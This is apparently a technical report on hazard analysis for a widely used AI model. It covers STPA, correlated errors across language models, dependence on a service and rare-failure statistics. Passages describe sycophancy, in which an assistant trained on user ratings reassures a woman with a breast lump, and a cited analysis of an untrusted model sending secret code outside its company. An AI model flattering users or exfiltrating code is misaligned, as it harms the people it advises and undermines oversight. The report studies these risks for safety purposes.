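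That multiplication is valid only if the events are independent. Parents who ask an assistant about a dose may well be asking because they have lost the packet. If 6 in 10 can't check the packet, the figure is 300 a week, not 50. Predicted failure rates can be wrong by much more than this, even for hardware. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

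A fault tree can't reveal an outcome that nobody thought to put at the top. Koessler and Schuett also suspect that fault trees are too simple on their own for catastrophic risks from AI, which involve economic, political and social factors as well as broken parts.

Bow-tie diagrams are easier to draw. The analyst puts one event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, draws lines connecting them to the event, and marks on each line the controls that should interrupt it. Suppose the event is that the assistant gives an adult dose for a child. The controls on the left might be a rule that the assistant must first ask the child's age and a filter that blocks doses if no age has been given. Those on the right might be a reminder to read the packet and a poison centre's telephone number. Koessler and Schuett recommend bow ties to AI companies because they are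 simple and focus on controls.

A bow tie can make protection look better than it is, because readers tend to assume that the controls fail independently. If the model and the filter each miss 1 in 100 dangerous cases independently, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But a developer might well build the filter from a smaller copy of the same model, and then an unusual spelling of a drug's name could get past both. In the worst case, the filter misses every case the model misses, and 1 in 100 still gets through.

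### Accidents in which no part fails

Leveson and Thomas say these methods are weak because they all divide a system into parts, analyse each part separately and combine the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and don't affect each other through feedback loops. The assistant's planned update is a feedback loop, since users' ratings change the model, which then produces the replies that users rate next.

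Their examples include rental cars that stopped the ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as a car on a ferry does. The device disabled the cars at sea, and nobody could drive them off until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries had both worked as designed, so a list of their possible failures would not have included this problem.

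System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control decisions and interactions as well as broken parts. A controller is anything that directs something else, such as a person, a committee or a program. It issues commands, receives feedback, and decides what to do next based on its process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. Accidents often happen because the process model is wrong. In 2012, a Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop faster, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment.

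STPA assumes that the analyst can identify who controls what and what each controller knows. A developer's release process meets this assumption fairly well, since it has named people, written rules and a limited number of decisions. A model's internals don't, because nobody can read a process model from the parameters. Users are a mixed case, because they make decisions that matter but nobody designed their behaviour.

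### STPA on the assistant's update loop

The analysis has four steps. In the first, the analyst names the losses that the people concerned would find unacceptable, and then the hazards that could lead to them. For the invented assistant, two losses and three hazards are enough:

- **L1:** People die or suffer physical or mental illness.
- **L2:** People lose money, work or relationships because of bad advice.
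- **H1:** The assistant agrees with users or reassures them when this is bad for them (L1, L2).
- **H2:** A harmful version stays in use (L1, L2).
- **H3:** The assistant advises on the wrong details about a person, or without details that the user believes it remembers (L1).

Turning each hazard round gives a safety constraint, such as "a harmful version must not stay in use".

The second step is to draw the control structure, usually as boxes joined by arrows for commands and feedback. The same information fits in a table:

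| Controller | What it directs | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release board (the developer's senior managers) | The version in use | Try a version on some users, release it, withdraw it | Test scores, average ratings, complaints |
| Training team | The training process | Choose which ratings to use, how much they count and when to stop | The average rating of the new version's replies |
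| Training process | The model | Make some kinds of reply more likely | Ratings of individual replies |
| Model | Users' decisions, in part | Advise, reassure, warn | What the user types next |
| Users | The next version of the model | Rate a reply | The reply and, much later, what happens to them |

A product team would normally call the ratings in the table feedback, because they show the developer what users think. Once the training process uses them, they also act as commands that change the model. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes a similar ambiguity in a hospital alarm, which is feedback if the doctor may ignore it and a command if the hospital requires the doctor to act on it. Users eventually find out what happened to them after they followed the advice, but the table has no row for that information reaching the developer.

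In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. According to Thomas (2013), a command that safety requires may be missing, an unsafe one may be given, a potentially safe one may come too early or too late, or a command may stop too soon or last too long. The analyst doesn't yet consider how likely these problems are or whether safeguards exist.

| Command | Missing | Given, but unsafe | Wrong time or order | Too short or too long |
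|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user rates a reply | People whom a reply has harmed don't return to rate it (H1) | A user gives top marks to a reply that wrongly reassures her (H1) | Users rate advice within seconds, before they know whether it was right (H1) | Not applicable, since a rating is one click |
| The team trains on ratings | The model repeats a dangerous error that users keep marking down (H2) | The team uses ratings from conversations about symptoms, where a pleasing reply can do harm (H1) | The team does this after the safety training and weakens its effect (H1) | The team continues after higher ratings have stopped meaning better replies (H1) |
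| The board tries the version on 1% of users | Everyone gets the new version at once (H2) | The trial leaves out people who share an account with their family (H3) | The board approves the full release before the results arrive (H1) | The trial lasts a week, but the harm takes months to appear (H1) |
| The board withdraws a version | The board leaves a harmful version in use (H2) | The board restores the old version, which has no memory, and users assume that it still knows about their allergies (H3) | The board waits three weeks while complaints accumulate (H2) | The board ends the withdrawal before anyone has found the cause (H1, H2) |

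People in a workshop could easily overlook some of these entries because they involve precautions that seem safe. Here, withdrawing a bad version creates a danger of its own. The one-week trial with 5 million users would include only about 100 extra postponed visits to the doctor at the rate assumed earlier, which is too few to notice.

The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. For example, the training team uses ratings from conversations about symptoms. A woman writes that she found a lump in her breast a month ago and hopes it's nothing. One possible reply tells her to see a doctor this week, and another tells her that most lumps are harmless and that she is sensible not to panic. The second reply relieves her, and she rates it higher than she would have rated the first. Many other users do the same, so the training process makes reassuring replies more likely.

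The average rating rises, and the release board, which treats it as a measure of quality, approves the new version. More people now receive reassuring replies, and their high ratings go into the next round of training. The woman waits six months, and nobody at the developer hears about it. If the lump is cancer, it may have become much harder to treat by then.

No part has failed in this scenario. The woman gave an honest rating, the training process did what its designers intended, and the board followed its rule. The mistake is in the training team's process model. A rating measures whether a user liked a reply at the time, but the team believes it measures whether the reply helped them. The replies please users but also harm them, and the ratings don't record the harm.

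Late withdrawal has a related cause. The board watches the average rating for signs of trouble, but that rating rises as this hazard gets worse. Complaints might reveal the problem, but support staff file them under dozens of subjects and nobody adds them up.

Another scenario involves both planned changes. The memory team and the training team test their changes separately, and both changes pass. Once they are combined, the assistant has stored the fact that one user dislikes doctors and has learned in training that people like agreement, so its advice to her becomes less firm over the months.

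The analyst turns each scenario into requirements. For these scenarios, the developer could exclude ratings from health conversations or have doctors judge a sample of the replies in those conversations. It could also contact some users, with their consent, a few weeks after they asked about symptoms. The release board could use at least one measure that can get worse while ratings improve. Both changes could be tested together on accounts with a long history.

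The example benefits from hindsight. Its main scenario resembles a problem that developers already know about. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too agreeable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists increased sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, as a risk that a developer might knowingly accept when it trains on human feedback. Anyone who already knows the problem can draw a control structure that leads to it. The example therefore explains how STPA works, but it doesn't show that a team would have found the problem beforehand.

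A fairer test would give analysts the design of a real system without telling them about its later accident. Leveson and Thomas report that people have done this in other industries, and that in some cases only STPA found the cause. They also say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. These results are impressive if true, but Leveson and Thomas developed STPA themselves and refer readers to workshop presentations for the details.

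### Studies that apply these methods to AI

In the 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about how they handled social and ethical risks, and asked for their first impressions of FMEA and STPA. The participants thought both methods could give useful structure to otherwise inconsistent work, but expected them to be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and only two participants were software engineers. Nobody tried the methods on a product, so the study is evidence about whether such people would be willing to use them. In an earlier study with eight participants, Martelaro and colleagues were more pessimistic. They concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine-learning systems, and found that teams lacked incentives and underestimated the effort involved.

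Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on three systems with specific uses: an alarm for blood infections in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three boundaries for each system and a control diagram for each boundary, making nine diagrams in all. The steps needed few changes. Some losses, such as loss of privacy or creativity, were unlike those in aviation, and the researchers took many of them from published taxonomies. They repeatedly found that the people who build a model get no feedback from the people who collected its data. The researchers turned their experience into a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) and had four graduate students try an early draft, mainly to make it clearer.

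This is reasonable evidence that an analyst can complete an STPA of an AI system with a defined purpose and produce sensible results. It doesn't show how many hazards the analysis missed, because the study didn't compare STPA with another method or check its results against known accidents. The researchers also describe a weakness that matters at population scale. STPA represents every relationship as control and feedback, which is a poor fit for influence between people. For example, the diagram has no natural way to show users copying medical advice from each other.

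*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is closer to the worked example because it covers both a general-purpose model and the organisation around it. In the analysis, a hypothetical AI company uses a model of unknown trustworthiness for its own research, and the danger is that the model sends secret code outside the company. Mylius lists 18 hazards and traces one of them to four unsafe control actions. In one scenario, a security team detects an attempt but delays the shutdown because managers want the research finished. In another, the software orders a reset of the model's memory, but a bug prevents it and nobody checks whether it worked.

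Mylius finds that STPA identified causes that an earlier safety argument for the same case, meant only as a sketch, had not spelled out. He doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them. The exercise was done on paper, with no real deployment and no second team using another method. He recommends that companies run a pilot with one or two people and record both its cost and the new scenarios it finds. That would be a much better test, and it sounds affordable. He cites a Google pilot on service reliability, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Correcting those defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

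Leveson and Thomas call STPA cheaper than older methods, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. The paper proposes that a language model do part of the work, then applies STPA to the resulting tool. The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unrecorded call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. A developer that uses its own assistant to analyse that assistant should expect such problems too.

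### A system with no fixed purpose

The main objection to this approach is that a general-purpose system has no fixed function or operating conditions. Feakins and colleagues write that safety management always begins by defining the system and its context. For a car's brakes, that takes a few pages. An AI assistant is harder to define because it may be helping one person with a tax return, another with a poem and a teenager who is suicidal, all at the same time, and next month people will use it for something new.

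One response is to analyse a system within a defined use. Khlaaf borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on a city street in snow. Aviation regulators also approve a particular design under particular requirements, rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have become impossible to assess because nobody defines such limits for them, and she proposes a separate assessment for each intended use.

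Her version for AI describes a use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could arise, legally protected characteristics (such as age and race), and assets such as data or money. The assessor looks for hazards in combinations of these. One of her three examples is a skin-cancer classifier that misses tumours on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples. For the assistant, a domain might be "questions from adults, in English, about over-the-counter medicines for children aged 2 to 11, with memory off". An assessor can run an FMEA, a HAZOP or a fault tree on that domain.

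It is hard to keep users inside the domain. A self-driving car can refuse to start its automatic mode on a city street, but the assistant has to recognise from a few typed words that a question falls outside the domain. If the developer allowed questions about children's doses only in a special mode, and the software that recognises them missed 1 in 100, about 40,000 of the 4 million such replies a week would still fall outside the conditions the assessor analysed. Khlaaf wrote a position paper and didn't test whether a developer can enforce such a domain.

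The other response is to analyse the organisation's own controls, as the worked example does. The model may have no fixed purpose, but the release board does, and so do the people who decide on training, updates and withdrawals. The example's results apply to any subject users might raise, because a board that judges quality by ratings will miss the same problems in medicine, money and divorce. But the analysis can't predict which of the many combinations of language, subject and user will produce a dangerous reply. It can only identify decisions that would let such a reply reach users or go uncorrected.

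The evidence only partly supports the two replies. The three systems in the 2024 study all had specific uses, so they support the claim that STPA works on a bounded use, and the analysis by Mylius suggests that it can be applied to a developer's controls. Neither study examined a live product with hundreds of millions of users or compared its results with those of an ordinary workshop. A developer has good reason to try both approaches, since they take fairly little effort compared with dealing with a harmful release, but it shouldn't treat a finished analysis as proof that it has found most of the hazards.

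Dividing the assistant into bounded uses also means studying the parts separately and combining the results, a practice Leveson and Thomas criticise. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 applications, from conservation to law. An assistant could pass a separate assessment for each and still cause harm that arises only because the same people use it for all of them.

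## Finding harms that arise from many uses together

A test of single conversations measures a rate, such as one bad reply in 10,000. The rate doesn't show whether the bad replies all go to the same people, whether other sources repeat them, or how millions of replies that look fine add up. So an assistant can pass every such test and still harm a society, in four ways:

- **Correlated failure:** many people or organisations suffer the same error, so a second opinion doesn't catch it.
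- **Feedback:** the system changes what people write, believe or do, and their behaviour then changes the system.
- **Dependence:** people give up the alternatives to a service that they can't quickly replace.
- **Small average shifts:** a slight change in nearly everybody puts many more people at an extreme.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers screen job applications, and each wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1 to the power of ten, or 1 in 10 billion. If they all use one model that makes identical decisions, the chance is 1 in 10. An auditor who examined only one employer would find a 10% error rate in both cases.

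Most real arrangements lie in between. Each employer might have its own software, but one CV in ten might have an unusual layout that every program handles badly. If the programs wrongly reject 55% of those CVs and 5% of the others, the overall error rate is still 10%. Or all ten employers might accept one vendor's verdict on a quarter of the applicants and judge the rest independently.

| Arrangement | Correlation between two employers' errors | Qualified applicants whom all ten reject |
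|---|---|---|
| Independent judgements | 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Separate software, same difficult CVs | 0.25 | 1 in 4,000 |
| One vendor's verdict on a quarter of applicants | 0.25 | 1 in 40 |
| One shared model | 1 | 1 in 10 |

In the two middle rows, the employers have the same error rate and the same correlation between any pair, but the results differ by a factor of 100. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more systems all fail together, so an assessor has to count the joint failures directly.

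*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means no more joint failures than chance would produce. Two employers sharing a model with a 10% error rate would score 10, and ten would score a billion, so the measure is only useful for comparing groups with the same number of systems and similar error rates.

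Researchers tested whether shared components cause shared failures. They trained several models on credit and census records to predict different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In one condition all the models learned from the same records, and in the other each learned from its own random sample. Error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, but sharing records generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong. The effect showed up for individuals but hardly at all for racial groups, so a fairness audit that compared only groups would have missed it.

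Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. On photographs of faces, models built on a shared base had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. On text, the result depended on how they adapted the shared model to each task. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that two products fail the same people just because they use the same model. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) did find shared failures in systems already in use, across several settings, and improving the individual models mostly didn't reduce them.

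### Do shared models leave more people without a job?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that it is a mistake to conclude from the example of the ten employers that a shared model would put a tenth of qualified people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and every job is filled, ten people go without, however the employers choose. Under a shared model, someone the first employer narrowly passes over may rank first at the next, because the person hired has left the pool. Under separate algorithms, a person can end up without a job even though every algorithm ranked her second. A shared model changes which people miss out, but it increases the number only if employers leave jobs empty.

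Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in a shared model, because discrimination is easier to find and correct when one ranking produces all the outcomes. But they accept that a single algorithm leaves out information that several different algorithms would supply, and that it tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate.

A simulation with real CVs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports both sides. Simulated firms used language models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates for any of the jobs. In a further simulation, each firm hired one person and applicants could choose between offers. When all the firms shared a single model,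 the people who found jobs got places they liked better, because the favoured applicants had several offers. The firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies, which were more accurate than a random selection but also more alike.

An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), models the firms' side of the problem. Two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

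If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second always gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate. If they use separate evaluators, their top choices often differ, and the second firm then gets its own top choice, who is better on average than a second-ranked candidate. So if the algorithm and the evaluators are equally accurate, sharing a ranking gives the second firm a worse hire on average. If the algorithm is somewhat more accurate, each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does. But the second firm then also faces a rival that is more likely to hire the best candidate first. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, there is always a level of accuracy at which both firms adopt the algorithm and both would have been better off if neither had.

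This result is striking because it involves no shock or malfunction. It holds only at some levels of accuracy, though, and an algorithm that is much better than the evaluators is still worth sharing. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a related hiring model and concludes that it doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

Hedden and Raghavan's main argument against the worry about exclusion doesn't apply to advice, because correct answers, unlike jobs, aren't limited in number. Suppose a parent asks the invented assistant about a dose and then checks with her clinic. If the clinic uses the same assistant and gets the same wrong reply, the second opinion doesn't protect her, and no other parent gets a better answer as a result.

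### How often different models make the same mistake

The clinic might use a different company's model, and whether that helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. For 349 models on another set of questions, which usually had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

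Recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two replies was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would supply as much statistical information as *n* correlated ones:

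n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three models, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The researchers also made ten judges from five smaller open-weight models (models that anyone can download) by giving each model two different sets of instructions. These judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. If a developer has three leading models check a medicine dose and they all agree, their agreement is equivalent to well under two independent confirmations, rather than three.

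Other tests give similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

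Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, a few mistakes in the answer key would change the result a good deal. Chen works for a company and is the preprint's only author, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the measurement.

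There is also good reason to doubt some of these numbers. Two models with nothing in common would still tend to fail on the same questions if some questions were harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used, this time allowing for difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

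But their method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between those models disappeared, because a question that every model failed looked hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. The researchers say they can't tell whether the models are independent or so similar that the method can't detect the correlation. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement.

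Hossain and colleagues partly address this by estimating difficulty from a separate group of weaker models. When they accounted for difficulty, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because what is hard for a weak model may not be hard for a strong one.

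Some researchers find much less similarity. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. The better models were more independent, which is the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that when researchers use language models to measure something in a text, such as its tone, the choice of model can still change the result. Newer models agreed more in that study, partly because they counted more correctly. Agreement on correct answers is desirable, so overall agreement doesn't measure danger.

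The remedy depends on whether the models share a flaw or the question is hard, though the cause makes no difference to the people who get the wrong answer. If all the models learned the same outdated dose from the same web pages, a source with different data would help. If the question is hard for everyone, the assistant should probably send a parent asking about the dose to a pharmacist.

The developer could collect 2,000 real questions about children's medicines, put them to its own assistant, the clinic's tool and the main competitors, and have pharmacists mark the answers. The most important result is how many questions get the same dangerous answer from all of them. The questions should be open-ended, as they are in real use. When Chen re-asked a set of multiple-choice science questions in open-ended form, all the models were wrong on 12.7% of them.

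A developer that wants a second model as a safeguard can also look for one that fails differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often doesn't produce this variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. It measured how alike two models' raw text was by how well a compression program could shorten one model's replies when given the other's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most alike pairs and 0.086 for the least alike. Whether the replies had similar meanings made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). Using a different model therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since even the least alike pairs failed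 together more often than chance would predict.

### Feedback between the assistant and its users

The earlier analysis of the update loop covered one kind of feedback, in which users reward reassuring replies and training produces more of them. In another kind, millions of people write with an assistant and pick up some of its habits, and the developer then trains the next version on what they wrote.

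*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which writers and an AI assistant repeatedly move towards each other's style. In the model, the population either settles on a single style or keeps a different one for each writer, depending on two decisions by the developer. The developer decides whether everyone shares one assistant or each writer has a personalised one, and whether users' writing changes the assistant's later behaviour.

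An assessor who tracks only averages could miss users' styles becoming more alike. Suppose the shared assistant's style exactly matches the average of its users' styles, and every month each user closes 5% of the gap between her own style and the assistant's. The average stays the same, but the differences between users shrink by 5% each month, and after 14 months they are only about half as large (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). The fixed 5% is a strong assumption, since some people deliberately avoid sounding like a machine.

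The developer's two planned changes would have opposing effects. Training on everyone's ratings would pull the assistant towards one style that most people like, while memory would help preserve variety by letting it adapt to each user. But with memory, the assistant could also repeat a user's views back to her until she is surer of them than she should be. The developer can't tell which effect is larger by testing the two changes separately.

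There is evidence of convergence in text. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* cites experiments in which help from a language model made different people's writing, ideas and cultural style more alike, as well as studies that found more of the models' favourite words in academic papers and talks. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which different models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than different people's answers did. But a person can accept the assistant's phrasing and keep her own opinion, so similar text is weak evidence about what people believe. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) gives developers a reason to be wary of simulating a varied public with several models, since they may mostly be measuring how much those models agree.

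As a better check, the developer could delay the new version for a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with users who have it, measuring the spread of opinions and writing styles in each group as well as the averages. It should also set aside a collection of text that people wrote before they had such assistants. Repeatedly training models on model output can make them worse and cause them to lose rare kinds of text, and without an older collection for comparison, people may not notice what is missing.

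### Dependence on a service that nobody can quickly replace

Dependence on an assistant can cause harm even if every reply is correct. The better an assistant becomes, the less reason a clinic has to keep a nurse who answers messages, or a parent to keep a book about children's illnesses. After a few years the clinic may have nobody who remembers how to do the work. If the service then goes down, doubles its price or withdraws a feature, people may no longer have an alternative.

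Tests of the model can't reveal the harm from an outage, because that harm comes from the absence of replies. At 10 billion replies a week, the hypothetical assistant writes about 60 million an hour. If 30% of those requests went to a competitor during an outage, the competitor would receive 18 million extra requests an hour. If it had room for only 5 million, it would fail too, and its own users would lose their assistant even though they didn't rely on the first service.

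An assessor should find out who would be in trouble after an hour, a day and a week without the service. For most people, a day without help on a poem or a tax return is only a nuisance, so the assessor can concentrate on organisations that have built the assistant into urgent work and on people with no other source of advice in their language. Users' statements that they could easily switch aren't very good evidence. A better test is to have a few clinics work without the assistant for a day, with staff ready to restore it if a patient needs it.

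### Small average shifts and the tail of a distribution

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained in the 1980s why a slight change in a whole population can matter more than a large change in a few people. Most heart attacks, for example, happen to the many people whose blood pressure is a little too high, rather than to the few whose pressure is very high. In 1990 Rose and Day compared 52 groups of adults in 32 countries and found that a group's average blood pressure closely predicted how many of its members had dangerously high pressure, with a correlation of 0.85. The extreme cases seemed to be part of the population's distribution and to move with it.

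The same reasoning applies to an assistant that changes attitudes slightly. Suppose people's reluctance to see a doctor follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and those more than two standard deviations above the average avoid doctors even when they are seriously ill. They make up 2.28% of the population, or 11.4 million of the assistant's 500 million users. If a more agreeable version raises everyone's reluctance by 0.1 standard deviations, the cutoff is only 1.9 standard deviations above the new average. The share beyond it rises to 2.87%, or 14.4 million people, which is about 3 million more than before.

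Nobody would notice such a shift in themselves. In men's height, it would be about 7 millimetres. But an experiment could detect it fairly easily. With a good questionnaire, a trial comparing two groups of about 1,600 people each would have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between their averages. Detecting the rise from 2.28% to 2.87% directly would take about 11,000 people per group, so for this sort of harm it is much cheaper to measure the average and calculate the change in the tail.

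The calculation assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount and that the spread stays the same. An assistant might instead influence only people who were already close to the average. The spread might also narrow, since the studies of writing suggest that assistants make people more alike. If it narrowed by 5% while the average rose by 0.1, the share above the old cutoff would still be 2.28%. An assessor should therefore measure the spread as well as the average and, if possible, confirm the result in the people near the cutoff.

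The same shift would also change the other end of the distribution. About 2.4 million fewer people would be more than two standard deviations below the old average, in the group that goes to the doctor about everything. Some of the people who left that group would be better off. The overall effect on people's health has to be measured, which a later section discusses.

### What financial regulators do

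Financial regulators have worked on similar problems since the 2008 crisis, when banks that looked sound individually failed together. Bommasani and colleagues note that Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2022, was concerned about many firms building on the same few AI models. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks and regulators, listed dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets among the main ways AI could endanger the financial system.

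Regulators use three kinds of tool. The simplest is a set of indicators for identifying which banks would do the most damage if they failed. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks on their size, links with other institutions, complexity, cross-border business and how hard their services would be to replace. Banks with high scores must hold more capital, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything.

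Analysts use network models to trace how one bank's failure can cause others. Suppose Bank A can't repay 8 billion euros that it owes Bank B, and B has only 5 billion in capital. B fails too, so the analyst calculates what B's creditors lose, and repeats this step until no more banks fail. In a stress test, regulators describe a severe event, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculate whether each bank would still have enough capital afterwards.

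Each of these has a rough equivalent for an AI service:

| Financial tool | What regulators examine | Check on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A bank's assets and commitments | Users and replies by subject, language and country |
| Interconnection | Lending and other links between institutions | Which clinics, apps and other AI products use the model or learn from its output |
| Substitutability | Services that few other banks could take over | Time needed to switch, spare capacity elsewhere, and how many errors the replacement shares |
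| Network model | Which banks fail after the first one | Whom an error or outage reaches next, and which "second opinions" come from the same model |
| Stress test | Capital left after a specified recession | Harm before detection, and how many affected users the developer can reach |

The stress test is probably the easiest to start with. Judging by the sample of past conversations, the assistant gives about 4 million replies a week about medicine doses for children. Suppose a bad update makes 1% of them wrong and the developer takes three days to notice. By then the assistant will have answered about 17,000 parents' questions wrongly. The team then asks whether the developer could find those conversations or has deleted them, whether it could warn the parents, how quickly it could restore the old version, and whether the clinics that use the assistant would hear about the errors. A team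 can go through this in an afternoon, before any such update exists.

The comparison with finance fails in several ways, the most serious being that there is much less data on AI use. Banks must report their assets, their debts and many of their links with each other, and auditors check the accounts. No AI company publishes a similar record of who depends on it for what. A developer knows its direct business customers but often not those customers' customers, and a clinic may not know which model its software supplier uses. With the data available now, a network model of the assistant would consist mostly of guesses.

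Losses in a bank network also follow fixed rules and have a common unit. If A owes B money and can't pay, B loses that amount. But a wrong dose in an AI system's reply causes harm only if somebody believes it, and different people will react differently to the same reply. A regulator can add up bank losses in euros, but an assessor can't add postponed visits to the doctor, lost jobs and less varied writing into one total. The closest equivalent to a bank's capital is the ability of people and organisations to manage without the AI service, which a regulator can't order a developer to increase by a set date.

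Finance has also misjudged the risk of joint failure. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of loans with formulas that inferred the chance of many defaults at once from the correlations between pairs of loans. Chen points out that estimates of joint failure among AI models go wrong in the same way. The example of the ten employers shows how large the error can be, since the same pairwise correlation was compatible with 1 shared rejection in 4,000 and with 1 in 40. A developer that borrows the regulators' methods should therefore avoid inferring joint failure from pairwise correlations.

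## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

The stress test above simply assumed that a bad update would make 1% of dose replies wrong. A risk register needs estimates of such rates, and most of the failures that matter will be much rarer than 1 in 100. An assessor therefore often has to estimate the rate of something that nobody has seen yet. (How many of the bad replies injure somebody is a separate estimate.)

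### What a clean test shows

A clean test, in which no reply fails, puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a tester checks *n* independent replies, each with the same probability *p* of failing. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester then works out how high *p* would have to be for that chance to drop to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of tests of that size would have found at least one failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

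If a test of 1 million replies produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million, which for the invented assistant still allows about 30,000 failures a week. The true number may be zero, but the tester can't tell from this result. A single failure in the test would raise the bound to about 4.7 per million. To show that there are fewer than 10 failures a week, the developer has to get the bound below 1 in a billion, which takes about 3 billion replies without a failure. The assistant takes more than two days to write that many.

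The rule assumes that the tester draws conversations at random from the ones real users have. A tester who samples 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 questions also has a million replies, but learns very little about any other question. The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. Nobody can read 3 billion replies, so another model has to grade them. If that model misses half the failures, the bound doubles. If it wrongly flags 1 good reply in 100,000, people have to read 30,000 false alarms.

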